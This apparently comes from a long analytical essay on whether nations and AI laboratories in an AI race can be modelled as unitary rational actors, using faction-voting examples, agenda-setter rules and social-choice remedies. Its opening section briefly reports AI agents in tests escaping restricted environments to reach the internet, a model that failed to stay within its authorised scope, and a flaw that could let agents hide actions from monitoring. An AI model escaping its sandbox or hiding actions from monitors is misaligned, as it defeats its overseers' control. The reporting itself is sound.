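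Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

The sequence of training, pausing, training, pausing and training again involves only two options, so by the test for a cycle, either somebody changed their mind or the circumstances changed. The circumstances changed each time. Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that allowed some of them to reach the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws and tightened network restrictions. The training it resumed was a different option from the training it had stopped, because OpenAI had since barred internet access.

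A single decision-maker with a fixed limit on acceptable risk would behave this way, and so would one who weighed the danger to the company's reputation. New information best explains the pauses and the shelved release. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI applied the same limit throughout. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart only on 23 October. By then, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety measures, had described several weaknesses they found in its internal systems earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

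The reports also attribute each decision to "OpenAI", so they don't show whether one body made them all. The safety committee may have ordered the pauses and management ended them, each applying a different limit, or the same executives may have done both.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Both then continued building more capable systems, which some readers may see as a contradiction.

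In a trust dilemma, a laboratory ranks mutual restraint first and restraint on its own last, so it should, without contradiction, endorse collective pacing and keep going until its rivals agree to stop. Neither endorsement reversed an earlier choice between the same options, so the letter isn't evidence of a preference cycle or of a change in who decides. It gave no new information about the danger, though it did show the companies' leaders how many of their staff were willing to sign.

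Counting signatures doesn't give the staff's ranking of three policies: every laboratory slows down, only their own does, or none does. Someone who puts joint restraint first may rank the other two in either order, and could sign in good conscience either way. The signatures are therefore little evidence of whether staff would support a pause by their own company. OpenAI's board learned much more about its staff's preferences in November 2023, when almost all of them made a specific threat.

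### A steady aim or a shifting coalition

On one reading of this record, each laboratory consistently aims to stay at the frontier, fix hazards when they appear, and slow down further only if rivals do too. Anthropic's change of policy, both companies' support for collective pacing and OpenAI's return to training after repairs fit this reading. So does Anthropic's argument to investors, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, that it will lose to rivals unless its AI helps build better AI.

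A laboratory giving up its place at the frontier with neither a rival's cooperation nor a specific hazard to fix would count against this reading, so the reading does not fit every possible decision. OpenAI's pauses come closest, but they were short and followed actual incidents.

On the other reading, a laboratory's stated aim is whatever the currently dominant group wants. Altman's removal and return support this reading, since a shrunken board prevailed first and then an almost united staff did. When OpenAI restructured, its formal purpose also depended partly on state officials outside the company. Under the original plan, directors would at best have had to balance the company's mission against shareholders' interests. According to Not For Private Gain, which campaigned on the issue, state attorneys general required the final charter to adopt the mission as the company's public benefit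 goal.

The evidence for shifting aims comes mainly from OpenAI and mostly concerns who would run the company or under what charter. The evidence for a steady aim comes from decisions about training and safety policy made while the same chief executives stayed in office. A laboratory could therefore act consistently while one group is in control and differently under the next. If so, a modeller could use one set of payoffs for a one-year race but would need a reason to keep it for a ten-year race.

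Internal records could decide between the readings:

| Record | What a steady aim would look like | What a shifting coalition would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for pausing and restarting training | Staff wrote them before an incident and applied them unchanged to the next | Whoever had the upper hand rewrote them after each incident |
| Drafts of Anthropic's February 2026 policy | Estimates of rivals' restraint fell while the goals stayed the same | The estimates hardly moved, but different people's goals prevailed |
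| Votes by directors and founders | Choices fit one ranking even as members come and go | Choices change with a seat or a casting vote, while continuing members' rankings stay the same |
| Releases that OpenAI's committee delayed | Management and the committee ranked the options alike | The result depended on which of them had the last word |

Testing for a cycle would also require each member's ranking of three or more policies, such as releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, releasing it only to a few vetted customers, and shelving it.

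Musk's lawsuit has made some internal information public, including Kolter's evidence about delayed releases and Sutskever's about the plan to remove Altman. Sutskever's account addresses whether Altman should go, but not how the four directors who dismissed him would have ranked the possible successors.

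## How to model an actor whose preferences may cycle

Outsiders rarely know how the ministers, directors or founders behind a decision rank three or more options, so a modeller often can't rule out a cycle but still has to include some player in the model. Duck of Minerva's *Rational Choice Agency and Structure* (2013), a blog post on international relations, argues that a model in which actors maximise expected utility needs to assume only that their preferences do not cycle, not that they are rational in the everyday sense. The post slightly overstates this, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also sets conditions on preferences over lotteries, but a cycle is enough to break any such model.

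### A player with no best reply

Suppose the factions' invented costs from the discussion of majority cycles apply when the rival is racing. Whatever policy the nation adopts, a majority then prefers another one. The nation therefore has no best reply to racing, so the rival cannot be racing in any Nash equilibrium where both sides choose definite policies.

The nation may still have a best reply to a different move. Suppose the rival halts and inspectors can verify it. These new numbers are also invented:

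| Own policy while the rival halts | Safe loss, l | Catastrophe, k | State power, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Private race | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Moratorium | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

If each faction keeps its earlier weights, the costs are:

| Faction | Project | Race | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 0.175 | 0.350 | 0.165 |
| Safety advocates | 0.720 | 1.040 | 0.170 |
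| Market advocates | 1.125 | 0.250 | 0.290 |

All three factions now prefer the moratorium to the project, and hawks and safety advocates prefer it to the race, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the rival also prefers to halt when the nation halts, a mutual halt is an equilibrium, even though no utility function represents the nation's preferences over the whole game.

In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a mutual halt and a mutual race are both equilibria, and the danger is that the two states end up in the race. Here the race is no longer an equilibrium, but only because the nation has no settled policy when its rival races. That doesn't make a race less likely. The nation will still do something if its rival races, and the model doesn't predict what.

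### A treaty that depends on what came before

Suppose nobody can verify that the rival has halted, so the factions rank a moratorium treaty just as they ranked halting alone. Whether the nation signs then depends on which policy is in force when the treaty is offered.

| Policy in force | Proposal | Supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private race | Sign the treaty | Safety advocates | Refused, 2 to 1 |
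| State-run project | Sign the treaty | Market and safety advocates | Accepted, 2 to 1 |
| Treaty | Leave it for a private race | Hawks and market advocates | Accepted, 2 to 1 |

A nation could therefore refuse the treaty while it is racing, sign it after setting up a state project, and then abandon it, all without an election, new information or any change of mind. A foreign government that wants the nation to sign would do better to wait for the state project, but it should not expect the nation to stay in the treaty.

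In these votes, each faction considers only the choice in front of it. Suppose instead that the project is in force, and everyone expects that the treaty, if adopted, would give way to a private race that would then last. A vote for the treaty is then in effect a vote for the race, which the safety advocates like least. They join the hawks in voting against the treaty, and it fails 2 to 1, although two of the three factions would prefer a lasting moratorium to the project.

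A supermajority rule for withdrawal changes this. If leaving the treaty takes more than two-thirds of the votes, the safety advocates can block withdrawal with their third. They can then safely vote for the treaty, which passes with the market advocates' support. The majority's preferences still cycle, but others can now rely on the nation's promise.

A strict withdrawal rule doesn't help a nation that starts with a private race. If the factions know that the treaty is on offer and hard to leave, the hawks will see that setting up a state project leads to a lasting moratorium, their last choice. They will vote with the market advocates to keep the private race, so the nation never reaches the point where it would sign. The rule would also hold the nation to the treaty if the rival cheated, unless the treaty allowed withdrawal for that reason.

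Real constitutions may put more checks on joining a treaty than on leaving one. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, but the Constitution doesn't mention withdrawal. President George W. Bush took the country out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote.

### Using the median faction

If the factions differ along a single line, the majority ranks the options as the median faction does, and a modeller can use that faction's payoffs as the nation's. This remedy takes the least work because the rest of the race model stays unchanged.

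It fails in the running example because the factions differ about state power as well as about the rival and catastrophe. A modeller who ordered them by how much they fear losing to the rival, compared with losing control of AI, would find the market advocates in the middle and predict the race. One who ordered them by how much weight they give to state power would find the safety advocates in the middle and predict the moratorium. But the race would lose a two-way vote to the project, and the moratorium would lose one to the race.

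The method also fails without warning. When the market advocates' weight on state power is below about 0.225, their favourite policy is also the Condorcet winner, so a modeller who used their payoffs would be right every time. Just above 0.225, their favourite becomes the race, which loses to the project in a majority vote.

### Making the leader the player

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has long argued that models of foreign policy should treat leaders, not states, as the players. In *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*, he says that realists drew their core ideas from the history of European monarchies, and so assumed that whatever the monarch wanted was the national interest. That assumption fits fairly centralised monarchies, but most governments today are democracies or autocracies with rigged elections, where leaders have different incentives.

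Leaders may knowingly harm the nation to help themselves. Bueno de Mesquita suggests two possible examples: Stalin's purge of his generals, and Kennedy's decision to risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba rather than risk impeachment for doing nothing, though Kennedy knew the missiles had hardly changed the strategic balance. Bueno de Mesquita also cites Downs and Rocke, who show that a leader who will probably lose a war may take risks that make no sense for the state. In an AI race, a leader who expected to lose office if the rival got ahead might accept a high risk of catastrophe, since falling behind safely would be no better for that leader's career.

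He claims that models with states as players often make wrong predictions. One such model, by Niou and colleagues, implies that a state able to turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one will never disappear, but Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union both disappeared. This is good evidence against that model but weaker evidence for treating leaders as the players, because the model's other assumptions could have caused the error.

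In the running example, a hawkish leader who decides alone has a best reply to whatever the rival does, choosing the project if the rival races and a moratorium if the rival verifiably halts, as in a trust dilemma. Modeling the actor as a single decider suits a laboratory whose founder can't lose a vote, or a policy that a president largely controls, such as chip exports.

Bueno de Mesquita himself stresses that leaders aren't completely free to act, because they have to take account of staff, constituents, generals and other governments, and often settle for a second or third choice. If a leader cares mainly about staying in office, the cycle can return. Suppose a challenger announces a policy after the leader does, and each faction supports whoever offers the policy it prefers. Whatever the leader has chosen, the challenger can offer something that two factions like better. The leader's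 own preferences are coherent, since holding office is better than losing it, but no policy guarantees that the leader will keep it.

Bueno de Mesquita also uses "the welfare of a nation-state" to mean the welfare of most of its citizens. When majorities cycle, this definition gives no fixed standard for judging a leader, because for every policy, some majority would have been better off under another.

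### Writing in the agenda setter

A modeller who knows how the government makes decisions can put that procedure into the race model. The model then contains payoffs for the agenda setter and the factions, and a rule for who may propose what, instead of payoffs for the nation as a whole.

Suppose the rival is racing, and a hawkish minister may make one proposal, which the factions accept or reject by majority vote.

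| Policy in force | Minister's proposal | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Private race | Project | Project |
| Project | None | Project |
| Moratorium | Private race | Private race |

A model that treats the hawkish leader as the player would predict the project in every row. The two models' predictions differ in the last row, where the minister can't get the project because two factions prefer the moratorium. The nation's response to its rival therefore depends on the policy already in force, which most race models leave out.

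This remedy needs more information than any other because the prediction depends on the exact procedure and on how far ahead the factions look. An analyst may be able to learn a company board's formal rules from its charter, but will seldom learn as much about bargaining among Chinese ministries. The procedure may also change during the race.

### Adding up the factions' costs

Another approach gives the nation a utility function by adding up its factions' utility functions. A 1989 conference paper by Christopher Achen, cited in Wendt's *The state as person in international theory* (2004), is titled *When is a State with Bureaucratic Politics Representable as a Unitary Rational Actor?* One answer, suggested by Harsanyi's theorem, is that a state can be represented this way when its government acts as if it were minimising a weighted sum of its factions' costs.

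In the running example, the moratorium has the lowest total cost when the factions have equal weights and the rival races. But the factions' costs have no common unit. One way to standardise them is to rescale each faction's costs so that its best policy has a cost of 0 and its worst has a cost of 1.

| | Project | Race | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of costs | 2.84 | 2.63 | 1.69 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1.717 | 1.724 | 1.188 |

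The moratorium stays first, but the project and the race swap places. Nothing about the factions has changed, so a modeller should not rely on the order of the last two.

The moratorium's lead is more secure. On the original costs, it holds unless the hawks have more than about four times the weight of each other faction, the market advocates have more than about seven times, or the safety advocates have less than about a fifth. But a modeller with no evidence about influence can't exclude these weights. For example, if safety advocates have almost no access to the government, the sum favours the race.

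A government might behave this way if its factions could compensate each other. Moving from the race to the moratorium leaves the hawks worse off by 0.105 and the market advocates by 0.155, and the safety advocates better off by 1.2. If these amounts were in money, the safety advocates could pay the others 0.26 in total and still be 0.94 better off, and everyone would vote for the moratorium. Factions do trade budgets, appointments and votes. But the safety advocates gain mainly a lower chance of catastrophe, which they can't trade, and they may have little else that the hawks want.

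### Deriving a utility function from the decision rule

Adding up utilities ignores how the group decides. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, point out that researchers who assume a group's utility is the average of its members' have not shown what process of decision would produce an average. They work from the process instead, in three steps:

1. They turn each member's utility for a project into a probability of approving it, which allows for errors and unpredictable influences.
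2. They combine these probabilities using the organisation's rule. If two members each approve a project half the time, a rule requiring both to agree approves it a quarter of the time.
3. They find the utility function that a single decision-maker would need to approve projects with the same probabilities.

Suppose two directors must decide whether to release a system. One values the release at 3 and the other at −2, where 0 means indifference. Under a common formula, a director with utility u approves with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>), which is 95% for the first and 12% for the second.

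| Rule | Chance of release | Equivalent single utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 11% | −2.05 |
| Either may approve | 96% | 3.13 |
| Average of the two utilities | 62% | 0.50 |

Csaszar and Eklund find that, in general, requiring unanimity gives an organisation roughly the lowest of its members' utilities and makes it more averse to risk, while letting any one member approve gives it roughly the highest and makes it more willing to take risks. A laboratory where any of several teams can launch a system may therefore act far more boldly than its average manager would. A race model could represent this by changing the laboratory's payoffs.

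The method works for a body that accepts or rejects each project on its own merits, but not for one whose pairwise votes cycle. To match the votes of the three factions, the project would need a higher utility than the race, the race a higher utility than the moratorium, and the moratorium a higher utility than the project, which is impossible.

### A set of possible choices, or a lottery

A modeller can also work out what follows from each policy the nation might adopt, without picking one. The uncovered set is a natural choice for the list of policies to consider, because it leaves out any option that loses to another option which also beats everything the first one beats. In the running example, it contains all three policies when the rival is racing, so it rules out nothing.

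Even a wide set of possible policies can be useful if the rival would respond to each in the same way. Suppose the rival would race whether the nation runs a state project, allows a private race or declares a halt that nobody can verify. The modeller can then predict that the rival will race without knowing what the nation will do. If the rival would halt in response to one of the three, the modeller has to report both racing and halting as possible.

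Some readers will want probabilities. A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each option so that no option can expect to win against a random draw from the lottery. Formally, if m(x, y) is the number of votes for x over y minus the number for y over x, the probabilities p must satisfy

$$\sum_x p(x)\,m(x,y)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every option } y.$$

With three equal factions, each policy beats one alternative by one vote and loses to the other by one vote, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the lottery gives each policy a probability of one-third.

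Suppose the factions are unequal, with 40 votes for the hawks, 35 for the market advocates and 25 for the safety advocates. The project then beats the race by 30 votes, the race beats the moratorium by 50, and the moratorium beats the project by 20. The maximal lottery gives the project 50%, the moratorium 30% and the race 20%, because each policy's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Oddly, a bigger majority for the race over the moratorium would therefore raise the chance of the project.

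There is little reason to expect a real government's choices to follow these probabilities. Governments don't choose policies by lottery, and the formula counts votes but ignores how much each faction stands to lose. In the equal case, the market advocates expect a loss of 0.75 from the lottery and 0.58 from the moratorium. The safety advocates also prefer the moratorium, so two of the three factions would vote to replace the lottery with the moratorium.

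Changing the probabilities would not help. If a lottery gives the race any chance, the hawks and safety advocates would prefer to move that chance to the project. If it gives the project any chance, the market and safety advocates would prefer to move that chance to the moratorium. If it gives the moratorium any chance, the hawks and market advocates would prefer to move that chance to the race. Every lottery gives at least one policy some chance, so a majority always prefers a different one.

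### Equilibrium without a ranking

In 1975 Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that a game can have an equilibrium even if its players' preferences are incomplete or circular. In an equilibrium, no player prefers any other policy available to it, given what the others are doing.

The theorem replaces transitivity with other conditions. Each player's possible policies must form a closed, bounded and convex set, where convex means that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in it. The policies open to a player must change smoothly with the other players' choices. The player's preferences must be continuous, so a small change in policies doesn't reverse a strict preference. Finally, no policy may be a weighted average of policies that the player prefers to it.

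Majority preferences can easily violate the last condition. In the example with export restrictions and safety requirements, the policy (5, 3) loses to three others:

| Alternative to (5, 3) | Supporters |
|---|---|
| (5, 0) | Market advocates and hawks |
| (6.8, 4) | Hawks and safety advocates |
| (3.2, 4) | Market and safety advocates |

These three points form a triangle around the nation's current policy, (5, 3), so the directions in which it prefers to move surround that policy. The theorem therefore doesn't apply. It would apply to a player with circular preferences if the changes that player preferred all lay to one side of its current policy.

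A supermajority rule can meet the condition. Suppose a group of n members deciding m issues requires more votes than Greenberg's limit of mn/(m + 1), and that members prefer policies closer to their ideal points. If a policy were a weighted average of policies that winning coalitions prefer to it, it would also be a weighted average of at most m + 1 of those policies. Any m + 1 winning coalitions share at least one member under this rule, and that member would prefer each of the m + 1 policies to their average. This is impossible, because the average can't be further from the member's ideal point than all the policies that make it up.

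A board of nine that requires seven votes therefore meets the condition on up to three issues. If its rival meets the conditions too, a race between them has an equilibrium even if neither has a complete ranking. There may be many equilibria, though, because the board will keep almost any policy near the middle of its members' ideal points, so the modeller needs to know where each side started.

### The remedies on the same example

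The table applies the remedies to the three factions, first when the rival is racing and then when it verifiably halts. "Setter" means the hawkish minister with one proposal.

| Remedy | Policy if the rival races | Policy if the rival verifiably halts | What the modeller must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median by fear of the rival relative to loss of control | Race | Race | That the factions differ only in this |
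| Median by weight on state power | Moratorium | Moratorium | That the factions differ only in this |
| Hawkish leader | Project | Moratorium | That the leader decides and will stay |
| Hawkish setter | Race if a moratorium is in force, otherwise project | Moratorium | The procedure and the policy in force |
| Sum of costs | Moratorium | Moratorium | A common unit and each faction's influence |
| Uncovered set | Any of the three | Moratorium | Each faction's ranking |
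| Maximal lottery | One-third each | Moratorium | Each faction's ranking and size |

The conclusion of a race model can depend on which remedy the modeler chooses. With the summed costs, the nation halts regardless of what its rival does. With the hawkish leader, it halts only if the rival does. With the market advocates as the median faction, it races whether or not the rival halts. A researcher could present any of these results as the nation's rational policy.

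The remedies give different results mostly where the majority's preferences cycle. When the rival verifiably halts, all but one of them lead to the moratorium, and the exception results from ordering the factions by the wrong concern.

### An order of work

These results suggest a sequence of steps for a modeller:

1. List what the factions disagree about.
2. Find out who controls proposals and who can veto them.
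3. Use a single ranking if the disagreement has one dimension or one person decides.
4. Otherwise, report the conclusions that hold for every faction.

Some apparent disagreements in the first step may not be about goals. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, re-examine Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which explained the same events with one model of a unitary government and two of a government made up of many actors. Bendor and Hammond classify such models partly by whether the decision-makers share goals, and note that coordination is difficult even when they do. If officials want the same thing but have seen different evidence, the model needs to include how information travels between them. A cycle among their current views may disappear once they share that evidence.

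For the second step, charters, voting rules and past decisions are usually more informative than public statements. If one faction can veto any change, the modeller may learn more from the policy in force than from all the factions' rankings.

The third step can often be done with an existing model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the median faction's values are enough if everyone agrees on the odds. Factions can still be far apart in this model. With two evenly matched states, and ignoring concerns about state power, the hawks in the running example would race whatever the rival did, the safety advocates would pause whatever it did, and the market advocates would do whatever they expected the rival to do.

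Roussel and colleagues call a situation in which both states race "Preemption", one in which both pause "Safe Harmony", and one in which each would pause if it trusted the other "Trust". Two states with the hawks' values would be in Preemption, two with the safety advocates' values in Safe Harmony, and two with the market advocates' values in Trust. Factions within one country can therefore describe the race as three different games. A modeller who places the country in one of these games should say whose values they used.

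The fourth step can still yield strong conclusions. While the rival races, the lowest possible loss is 0.35 for the hawks, 0.38 for the safety advocates and 0.425 for the market advocates. Under a verified mutual halt, their losses are 0.165, 0.17 and 0.29. Every faction therefore prefers a verified mutual halt to anything the nation could do while the rival races. This conclusion doesn't require a ranking for the nation, weights or information about the agenda. It does require the factions to agree on the odds, because otherwise their unanimous preference could be spurious in Mongin's sense.

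By contrast, each of the three factions favours a different policy when the rival races, so no conclusion about what the nation should do in this situation holds for all of them. A modeller who names one best policy for that case has chosen a faction or a decision procedure, and should state which.

### The case for a false assumption

A modeller may reply that a unitary model needs only to predict well. All models simplify, and Bendor and Hammond warn that a model can be too complex to analyse or to yield many testable hypotheses. Wendt, a theorist of international relations, argues that if the state were only a useful fiction, scholars should have replaced the concept with a more precise one by now. He compares states to atoms, which nobody can observe directly, and finds it hard to explain why theories that treat states as persons work so well unless states are in some sense real actors.

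Bueno de Mesquita disagrees with Wendt about how well such theories work, and neither offers a test that isolates the assumption of coherent preferences. The success Wendt describes can also be explained by vetoes, stable leaders and slow procedures. These make a state's policy steady, and steady policy is easy to predict with a unitary model even if the majority's preferences are circular.

The unitary model can fail when it predicts a choice between options that the nation has not yet compared. Suppose a nation replaces a private race with a state project, then replaces the project with a moratorium treaty. The model fits both decisions by ranking the moratorium above the project and the project above the race. By transitivity, it predicts that the nation will not leave the treaty for a private race. But if the nation is made up of the three factions, a majority will vote to return to the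 race.

A unitary model is a sensible first choice for a large electorate choosing among familiar parties, since evidence from elections suggests that its preferences will hardly ever cycle. It is also sensible for a company with one controlling owner, whose shareholder votes cannot cycle. The model is riskier for a cabinet or board that must weigh a rival, the danger of losing control and the concentration of power all at once, on questions it has never faced.

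Accurate predictions also don't justify every use of a unitary model. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium can be in a state's self-interest, which is a claim about what would be good for the state as well as what it might do. A model that correctly predicted a hawkish agenda setter's choices would not support the claim about what would be good for the state.
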